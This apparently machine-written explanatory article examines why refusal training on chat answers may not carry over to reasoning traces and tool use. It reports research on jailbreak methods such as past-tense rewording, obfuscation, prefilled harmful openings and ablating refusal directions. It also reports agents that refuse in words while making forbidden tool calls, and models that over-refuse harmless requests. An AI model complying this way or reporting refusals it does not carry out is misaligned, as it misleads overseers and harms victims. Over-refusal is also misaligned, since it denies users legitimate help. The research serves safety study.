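# Why safety training on direct answers may fail to transfer to reasoning and tool use

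## How refusal is trained, and the formats in which models now work

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that turn such a model into a public assistant train it to decline certain requests, for instance for help with fraud or weapons. In this refusal training, the model either imitates example refusals or earns a reward for producing them. The examples are typically chats in which the refusal is the first thing the model writes. Many models now work differently, writing pages of reasoning before they answer or operating other software. Whether a refusal learned in chat carries over to these settings depends a good deal on how a model produces text.

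### Text, one token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a request x and a reply consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is therefore a product:

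P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. The model can later contradict its opening but cannot erase it, and the opening strongly affects what follows. Nearly all the probable continuations of "I'm sorry, but I" are refusals, while nearly all those of "Sure, here is" are attempts to help.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

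Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that base models reproduce the patterns of that collection indiscriminately, including toxic ones. Developers then apply further rounds of training, together called post-training, to make the model follow instructions and to shape what it will and will not do.

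The first round is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Suppose a user asks for an email to a company's payroll office, written as if by a colleague, that tells the office to pay her salary into a different account. A training example would pair this request with a reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help you impersonate a colleague." Training adjusts the model's internal weights to make the example reply more probable, by minimising

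L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the example reply, and the model predicts each token given the example's earlier ones. It therefore learns to produce "can't help you" after "I'm sorry, but I" has appeared. This is one cause of what researchers call shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

Refusals need only be a small part of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which about 5% of refusal examples was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic requests. Developers can also set the balance between refusal and usefulness explicitly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a formula that weights the loss on harmful requests by α and the loss on harmless ones by 1 − α, so a larger α leads to more refusals but may make the model less useful.

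Preference training uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. For the payroll request, the preferred reply would be the refusal and the rejected one the forged email. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, and then train the language model to write replies that score well. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

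In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The scoring rule does not have to be a reward model built from human comparisons. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes a rule for GPT-5 that uses two scores between 0 and 1, s for compliance with the safety policy and h for helpfulness, and multiplies them to give the reward, r = h · s. A clear violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal has s = 1 but a low h, so its reward is lower than that of a refusal that offers a safe alternative. Both scores depend only on the request and the final answer, so the model's reasoning affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

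### The same request in three formats

A format is the form that a request and the model's response take. The payroll request can come up in three formats.

In a direct answer, the first token the model generates is already part of what the user reads, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry" or the "Subject" of the forged email. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model that answers directly cannot deliberate before it replies, so any decision to refuse must be made at the boundary between the request and the reply. The training example also put the refusal there.

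A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, with special markers separating the two, so the first token now belongs to the trace. For the payroll request, the trace might begin "Okay, the user wants an email to the payroll office", which neither refuses nor starts a forgery. Several hundred or several thousand tokens may follow before the answer begins, and the answer's first word depends on all of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues list three places where the model could decide whether to refuse: on the way into the trace, anywhere within it, or on the way from the trace to the answer. A trace may also state that the request is improper while the answer fulfils it, or the reverse, and the user usually judges only the answer.

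A tool call is structured output that makes outside software do something. To handle the payroll request with a mail tool, the model would name the tool and fill in fields for the recipient, subject and body. The first token may be a marker that opens the call or a word of text that announces the next step. The model can refuse in ordinary text instead of making the call, but the fields have no natural place for "I'm sorry". Once the call is complete, the software carries it out, so a later refusal can't stop it. An agent, meaning a model that pursues a task through tool calls, may make many of them. It might look up the payroll office's address and then the colleague's employee number before it sends anything, and neither lookup seems fraudulent by itself. Many agents are also reasoning models and write a trace before each call.

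Developers already test these settings separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one set of evaluations for harmful requests in conversation and another for malicious use of agents that write code or operate a computer.

The separate tests matter because, in many models, developers rely on refusal learned in direct answers to carry over to reasoning and tool use. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that reasoning models are mostly built from finished chat models and have much the same structure. Some receive little safety training of their own. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two distilled reasoning models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning traces of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. Both models were trained on about 800,000 samples from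 DeepSeek-R1, and its developers documented no separate safety stage. Any refusals must therefore come from the model each started as or from refusals among the samples.

The premise that models learn to refuse from direct answers alone fits some models less well than others. OpenAI's supervised stage for GPT-5, for example, already used examples with a reasoning trace. OpenAI also describes trained refusals as one layer of its safeguards, alongside later detection of misuse and classifiers that monitor the system's traffic. The question here is whether the refusal itself transfers, so that a model that declines the payroll request as a chat message also declines it after two pages of reasoning or when it can use a mail tool.

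### Two rates that belong together

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when nobody has disguised the request or tried to trick the model. This rate and the refusal rate on harmful requests need not add up to 100%, because a reply can also be incoherent or give safe general information without doing what the user asked. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

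A model that refused every request would have a harmful compliance rate of zero, and real training can move a model some way towards that. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models of eight or nine billion weights to refuse, then measured both harmful compliance and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Each cell in the table gives the harmful compliance rate followed by the over-refusal rate, both in percent.

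| Model | Before training | After supervised training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

By the first numbers, supervised training made Qwen3-8B much safer, but the trained model also refuses more than three in five harmless requests in the test set. Those requests were chosen because they sound alarming, so over-refusal would be lower in everyday use, but the increase is far too large to ignore.

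Testing only harmful requests can also hide the effect of a change of format. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four chat models harmful requests and harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in an obfuscated form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92% of the harmful and 10% of the harmless requests in plain text, but 99% of both in the obfuscated form. On harmful requests alone this looks like a small improvement, but the model's refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91% of the harmful and 30% of the harmless requests in the obfuscated form, so it scored worse on the usual measure but clearly distinguished better between the two kinds of request. The researchers therefore measure the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The obfuscated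 form reduced Llama's gap from 0.82 to 0.00, while Qwen's gap in that form was 0.61. A study that compares direct answers with reasoning or tool calls has the same problem if it uses only harmful requests.

A model can have low rates of both errors at once. On single harmful requests in seven languages, Anthropic graded 94.67% of Claude Fable 5.1's replies harmless when the model ran without added instructions, and 99.53% on its consumer site, where standing instructions include safety guidance. Over-refusal rates were 0% and 0.34%, respectively. The model always reasons before it answers, so these figures describe the second format and count against any claim that reasoning by itself undoes refusal. They don't show which part of the training produced the result. The balance between the two errors can shift again when models act as agents. In coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused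 malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Reading and changing the model's internal state

Refusal rates measure how often a model refuses, but not where in the process the refusal arose or was lost. To find out where, researchers look at activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token.

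A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) studied agents that search for material and write reports. It collected 5,234 replies, a little over half of them refusals, and trained a probe on the activations at the token that closes the reasoning trace. The probe distinguished refusals from other replies with 89.19% accuracy on replies it had not seen. A second probe, trained to detect harmful inputs, reached 91.12%.

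A refusal direction comes from an even simpler calculation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and position, and took the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

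The result is a direction, r, in activation space along which the two groups differ. Steering means changing the activations along such a direction while the model runs. When the researchers added r to the activations, models refused harmless instructions. One refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. When they removed the part of each activation that lay along r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. This held for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

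Later work has complicated the view that refusal depends on a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to replies that a question is incomplete, and found many of them clearly different. Yet adding any one of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) notes that it remains unsettled how many directions are needed to control refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a reasoning trace disrupts simple steering of refusal. In the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, removing a refusal direction increased compliance with harmful requests, but less reliably than in chat models, and it typically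 lowered performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. Results about refusal directions in chat models may therefore not hold for reasoning models.

A probe can detect information that is present in a model's activations but plays no part in its output. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what to infer from the mere presence of information in a network. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the features a probe for truth and falsehood detects differ from those that affect a model's answers. They split one model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked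 high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing those that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, compared with 1% for randomly chosen features.

That experiment concerned factual statements. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a case closer to refusal in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model with an unusual architecture. A probe on one component of the model scored 0.95 at separating harmful from harmless requests, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The probe could read the distinction there, but something else in the model controlled refusal. So a probe that detects a coming refusal halfway through a reasoning trace shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the answer depends on it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes too.

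## What it means for refusal to transfer, and how to measure it

Refusal transfers from one format to another to the extent that the same model, given the same request, is equally likely to refuse in both. Let p_f(x) be the probability that a model refuses request x in format f. The refusal lost in moving from a direct answer to format f is then

G_f(x) = p_direct(x) − p_f(x)

If a model refuses the payroll request 95% of the time as a chat message but 40% of the time when it has a mail tool, the loss is 0.55. A model with tools counts as refusing only if it neither makes a tool call that serves the request nor fulfils it in words. Researchers average the loss over many harmful requests, and also over harmless ones to track over-refusal.

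A comparison that measures whether refusal transfers between formats has to keep the model's weights the same. In one comparison, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) did this by using a single reasoning model and cutting its trace short, which forced it to answer early. Comparing a reasoning model with the chat model it was trained from doesn't keep the weights the same, because the extra training changed them as well as the format.

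Holding the request fixed is harder, because a model can't use a tool unless its input describes the tool. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept each harmful request the same and changed the surrounding instructions in steps. They began with plain chat, then told the model to act as an agent without giving it tools. Next they made the tools visible but asked for a reply in prose, once with and once without a standing instruction to call tools. Finally, they gave the model the tools and told it to use them. They phrased each condition's instruction in three ways and averaged the results. All eight models refused less often in the final condition than in chat, and the intermediate conditions help show where refusals began to decline.

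### The origin of the idea

Before reasoning models existed, researchers already suspected that safety training reaches only some of what a model can do. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why users could get chat models to break their developers' rules.

One reason refusal may fail to transfer is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a far larger and more varied body of text than its refusal examples cover. When an input falls outside those examples, such as encoded text or a request for an unusual output format, the model may still understand the request and carry it out competently instead of refusing.

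The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. Refusing may then mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless, or producing text that is very unlikely to follow the text so far. More refusal examples would not necessarily help, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards.

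Wei and colleagues tested both ideas by designing requests around them. These attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tried on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. When they removed the conflict from a request but kept its general shape, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful replies. They argued that making models larger would not solve the problem and might worsen the mismatch, because the models would gain more abilities that the refusal examples don't cover. These experiments all took place in chat, but the argument extends easily to new formats such as tool calls, which are an unusual kind of output and often come with an instruction to finish a task, which competes with refusing it.

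*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) later tested a much milder change, rewriting 100 harmful requests in the past tense with up to 20 attempts at each. As scored by one judge model, GPT-4o complied with 1% of the requests in their original wording, 57% after one past-tense attempt, and 88% within 20 attempts. With two other judges, the last figure was 65% and 73%.

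The researchers then added reworded requests, paired with refusals, to the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When these examples made up 5% of the data, harmful compliance on new requests fell from 74% to zero, but over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. The model could evidently learn to refuse the reworded requests, which fits mismatched generalization. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, also complied with 84% and 78% of the reworded requests, though their answers were often less specific.

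Newer models have replaced all of these, but refusal still depends on wording. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examined harmless requests that eight models wrongly refused. The researchers replaced one word, chosen for its likely influence on refusal, with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing words unlikely to influence refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

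### Four failures that look alike

Suppose a model refuses the payroll request in chat but sends the forged email when it has a mail tool. It may never have learned to refuse in tool calls, or it may have stopped refusing there after its developers trained it to complete tasks. Its activations may carry a refusal signal that has no effect on the call. Or its reasoning trace may start towards a refusal and then arrive at reasons to comply. Each explanation leads to the same email but implies something different about the model's training history and internal state.

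| Failure | Earlier version of the model, same format | Refusal signal inside the final model | Change that should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Complies | Weak throughout | Refusal examples in that format |
| Erased by later training | Refuses | Weaker than in the earlier version | Revising the later training |
| Present but not expressed | Either | Strong until just before the answer or call | Strengthening the signal at that point |
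| Overridden by reasoning | Either | Strong at first, weaker as the trace argues for compliance | Replacing the argument in the trace |

To tell whether a model never learned the habit of refusing or learned it and then lost it, researchers need copies of the model from different stages of training. Rodríguez and colleagues had only finished models, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the loss they measured began in pretraining, safety training or training for tool use. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) offers evidence that later training can erase the habit, since it traces increased compliance with harmful requests to training on harmless reasoning. Repairing a model with new refusal examples doesn't show whether it had ever learned to refuse, because the examples could have taught a new habit or revived an old one.

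A signal inside the model is also easy to misread, because recognising harm and preparing to refuse are partly separate processes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the directions for harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. Their cosine similarity was 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. But Rodríguez and colleagues found them closely aligned wherever they could estimate both. The results may differ because *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured harmfulness at the instruction, while Rodríguez and colleagues measured both directions at the last position before the reply.

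A sign of harm during a tool run therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was about to refuse. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the refusal signal directly in *Behavior Beyond Text* by restoring it in tool runs to its level in the matching chats. This prevented fewer than half of the unsafe calls in four of five models, so a suppressed signal along that one direction seems to be at most part of the explanation.

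The obvious way to test whether reasoning overrides refusal is to remove the reasoning. Refusals rose when Yin and colleagues cut reasoning traces short. But the same rise would appear if the model had never learned to refuse within traces, because a model with almost no trace is nearly back to answering directly, the format in which it learned to refuse. A better control would keep the trace's length and replace only its argument. It also helps to track when the refusal signal drops. Yin and colleagues found that it held up through most of the trace and fell sharply at the very end, which points to a refusal that was present but not expressed. *Self-Jailbreaking* describes models that come to treat a request as less harmful while they reason, which is closer to an override, and both can happen in the same model.

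### Two ways to count a failure of transfer

Conditioned divergence starts from the requests that a model refuses in text and asks what happens to them when tools are available. Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three. Each group poses one request as plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure to comply. If R is the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat, then

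D = (requests in R that lead to an unsafe call when tools are available) ÷ (all requests in R)

A call is classified as unsafe using twenty fixed rules, for example if a required approval is missing. Under ordinary tool prompts, D ranged from 10% to 52% across five models.

Counting unsafe calls alone is not enough to measure whether refusal transfers. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests, first as chat and then with tools.

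| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in text | 800 | 400 |
| Unsafe calls among these | 240 | 40 |
| Not refused in text | 200 | 600 |
| Unsafe calls among these | 60 | 260 |
| All unsafe calls | 300 | 300 |
| Conditioned divergence | 30% | 10% |

The two models make unsafe tool calls equally often, but Model A is three times as likely to make one on a request it refused in text. Its unsafe-call rate is 30% whether or not it refused the request, so its text refusals don't predict its actions. Model B makes unsafe calls on 10% of the requests it refused and 43% of those it didn't. Its main problem is that it refuses too few requests in text, and better transfer could prevent at most 40 of its 300 unsafe calls.

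Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can't lower D just by refusing rarely in chat. But the set R still differs between models. Model B may have refused only the most blatant requests, which are probably also the easiest to refuse when tools are available. A fairer comparison would use only requests that both models refused.

The other measure looks for a contradiction within a single run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, count the runs in which a model refuses in words and also attempts a forbidden call:

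S = (runs with both a written refusal and a forbidden call) ÷ (all runs)

The conditional rate instead divides by the number of runs with a written refusal, so operators can use it to judge how far to trust a refusal on the screen. It ranged from 1% to 79% across models and instructions. The model's final message counts as a refusal only if it declines the request and contains none of the personal data the researchers had planted.

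Suppose Model A, when it has tools, writes a refusal in 500 of its 1,000 runs and makes a forbidden call in 50 of those 500. Then S is 5% and the conditional rate is 10%, although D is 30%. The other 250 forbidden calls came without a written refusal, so S does not count them. A model that never refuses in words has an S of zero, however many forbidden calls it makes. The advantage of S is that it can be measured without a second version of the prompt for a matching chat.

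S also counts a model that looks up patient records and then declines to pass them on in the same way as one that makes a payment and then apologizes. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the lookup is itself the violation, because the query goes out as soon as the call runs. That is convincing for a payment, which may be irreversible. For a search whose results stay inside the system, the harm is smaller and depends on whether the model was allowed to see the data.

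### What can distort the comparison

In many paired tests, the wording changes along with the format. Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts never mention tools, while their tool prompts name specific ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole difference to the tools. The change in wording matters if one synonym can move refusal by 28 points. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote two versions of each prompt, one naming the tools and one stating only the goal. The choice of version significantly changed safe behaviour in only one of six models, GPT-5.2, by 10 points, so naming the tools can't explain most of the forbidden calls in that experiment.

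The two sides of a comparison are often judged differently as well, typically with a language model reading the chat replies and fixed rules checking the calls. In the most extreme case, the two sides measure different events. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) told two models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time and kept the prompts identical with and without a transfer tool. Without the tool, a forbidden transfer was impossible, so the absence of such transfers doesn't show whether the models would have obeyed the limit. The researchers did check the text for advice that broke the rules. They found none from Llama 3.1, but Mistral 7B gave such advice in 18% of runs in two of the five kinds of scenario.

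A judge that reads only the start of a reply can also miss harmful text that comes later. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a coding model after harmful fine-tuning. Of 68 harmful requests for which the model initially gave refusal a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 still led to harmful text later in the reply.

Some models look safe because they seldom use tools for anything. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern under neutral instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%, but Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the safe share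 was between 11% and 24% for every model. Counting only those runs is also biased, because making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and this measure excludes those successes.

A model may also withhold the call and do the harm in text. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, therefore used the same judge for replies with and without a call, and added the two kinds of harm together:

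P(harm) = P(call) · P(harm | call) + P(no call) · P(harm | no call)

They asked seven models to use a given web page for a harmful purpose. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of requests, and all of the resulting replies were harmful. When it did not fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. In total, it gave harmful replies to 67.2% of requests, almost nine times the rate found by counting only those that followed a tool call.

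Inability can also look like refusal. A model that can't produce a well-formed call, or loses track of the task in a long trace, will fail to carry out harmful requests without refusing them. Nawal and colleagues checked for this by asking the same models to summarise the same pages. The models called the tool 95 to 100% of the time, so general difficulty with the tool doesn't explain why they called it less often on harmful requests.

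Conditioned divergence can also be above zero by chance, even when refusal transfers fully, because it selects requests by the outcome of a single chat run. Suppose a model refuses each request with probability 0.8, both in chat and with tools, and makes an unsafe call whenever it does not refuse. One chat run over 1,000 requests will yield about 800 refusals. In the tool runs, about 160 of those 800 requests will lead to unsafe calls. D is then 20%, even though G is zero.

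Real models vary enough for this to matter. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave each of four models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times per prompt, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. For 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the verdict still changed for 5 to 12% of prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

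Running each chat prompt a second time would show how many refusals disappear without any change of format. Researchers can also calculate this number from earlier runs. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) did so for 265 requests that models had tended to refuse and that the researchers then rewrote to ask for a different product. At the original refusal rates, models would have complied every time with about 29 of the rewritten requests by chance alone, but they did so with 263.

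## Why refusal training mostly changes the first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of shallow alignment, the tendency of refusal training to change mainly the first words of a reply. A refusal that depends on those words may not appear when a model starts with something other than a direct answer, such as a reasoning trace.

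### Comparing chat models with their base models

The chat models that Qi and colleagues studied almost always began their refusals with the same few words. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then supplied such openings to the two base models, which had received no refusal training. Without an opening, the base models gave harmful replies to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the reply had to continue from "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. "I apologize" alone, which could also introduce a helpful answer, lowered both rates to about 14%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once begun, usually continues. Training can therefore make a model look safe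 by changing only the first words of its answers.

To see whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v as the next token, and q(v) is the probability the base model gives it. The divergence is zero if the models agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "I" and "Subject". If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.0. If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, it is about 0.005.

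The researchers prepared a harmful answer to each instruction and fed it token by token to the chat model and its base model, so both had read the same text at every position. The divergence between their next-token predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Several tokens into the answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 at later positions.

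KL divergence counts every difference between two models, including differences of style. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The curves therefore show where training changed the model, but not how much of the change concerns safety.

Models' behaviour gives more direct evidence. Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The model produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and 57.0% when given forty. It almost never did so when it wrote the opening itself. Many attacks on chat models work by getting the model past the opening words, where it would normally refuse.

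Another experiment tested whether limiting changes to the first few tokens of a model's answers during fine-tuning preserves its refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate at which it complied with harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their old values and left later tokens much freer. Harmful compliance then rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as it had without the penalty. The Gemma model stayed near 2% with or without the penalty, so harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals.

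### Why later tokens teach the model little

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to what is missing from the training data. People who write example replies don't start to help with fraud and then refuse halfway through a sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one. Training can also bring the probability of a whole harmful reply close to zero by making its first token very unlikely, even if every later token remains as likely as before.

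That explains why models don't learn to refuse in the middle of a harmful answer, but not why the later tokens of refusals, which are in the training data, change the model so little. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of language models to continue a text the way it began. The base model can already finish a refusal once it has started, so training on the later tokens teaches it little.

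The reason lies in the training loss, which for a single correct token y with probability p_y is ℓ = −log p_y. A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one score z_v for each token v in the vocabulary:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Substituting this into the loss gives

ℓ = −z_y + log Σᵤ exp(z_u)

and differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂ℓ/∂z_v = p_v − 1 if v is the correct token, and p_v otherwise.

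The gradient is thus the predicted distribution minus a distribution with all its probability on the correct token y. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, raising the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowering every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Upward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
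| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Given the payroll request, a base model might assign probability 0.02 to the "I" that begins "I'm sorry" and 0.99 to "can't" once it has read "I'm sorry, but I". The gradient on the target token's logit is then 98 times as large for the opening token as for the later one. The chain rule multiplies the logit gradients by how strongly the logits depend on the model's weights. Lyu and colleagues assume an upper limit on that dependence, so a tiny gradient on the logits can make only a tiny change to the weights.

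Suppose that beyond some position the base model gives every next token in the training replies a probability above 1 − ε. For both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, the gradient from those positions provably shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε, and the trained model's predictions there stay close to the base model's.

Real models don't meet this condition. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off near 0.5. At that value, every possible distribution satisfies the theorem's bound on the softmax derivative. The proof also starts from the base model's weights and covers later training steps only while the total change in the weights stays small.

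In the table, the average push equals one minus the average probability, so later tokens with an average probability of 0.5 still push about half as hard as a very surprising opening token, and there are far more of them. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long. Three hundred pushes of 0.5 would easily outweigh a few of 0.98 if they all pointed the same way.

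The later words of a refusal probably don't need to be near certain for training to leave them mostly unchanged. After "I can't help", one training example may continue "with that" and another "you impersonate a colleague". Each example raises the probability of its own next token and lowers that of the other. Averaged over many examples, the push on a token equals its frequency in the training data minus the probability the model already gives it. If the base model continues refusals about as people write them, the pushes largely cancel, even though no single continuation is close to certain. Lyu and colleagues similarly note that a probability of 0.5 is high for open-ended text, which can be worded in many ways. The explanation is therefore plausible in a weaker form than the theorem, but it depends on how closely base models match the training refusals, which can't be determined from average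 token probabilities.

Bach and colleagues had offered a different gradient-based explanation, in which models learn less at later tokens because of their position. They argued that an early token influences every prediction after it, while a later token influences fewer, and its training signal has to pass through a longer context. A refusal that begins late in a reply should be hard to learn if position is the main obstacle, but easy if predictability is, because a refusal is very surprising after a harmful opening. Experiments with such late refusals favour the predictability explanation.

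### Deepening refusal, or moving the decision

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of harmful requests in which a refusal could interrupt a harmful answer. Half the time the refusal came immediately, as in ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it came after a random number of tokens of the harmful answer, from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% before this training to 2.8% after it. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against the same comparison model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

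The effect of this training extends beyond the positions it covers, but it weakens with distance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a Gemma-2-9B model trained to interrupt harmful answers within the first 100 tokens. Given 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the standard chat model.

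Preference training can reach later tokens without such artificial examples, because the rejected reply in each pair is a whole harmful reply. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started from three open models whose refusals other developers had removed. They sorted the training pairs by how closely the model's own reply resembled the safe reply, then trained in three stages from easy to hard. Each later stage penalised the model for moving away from the version produced by the previous stage.

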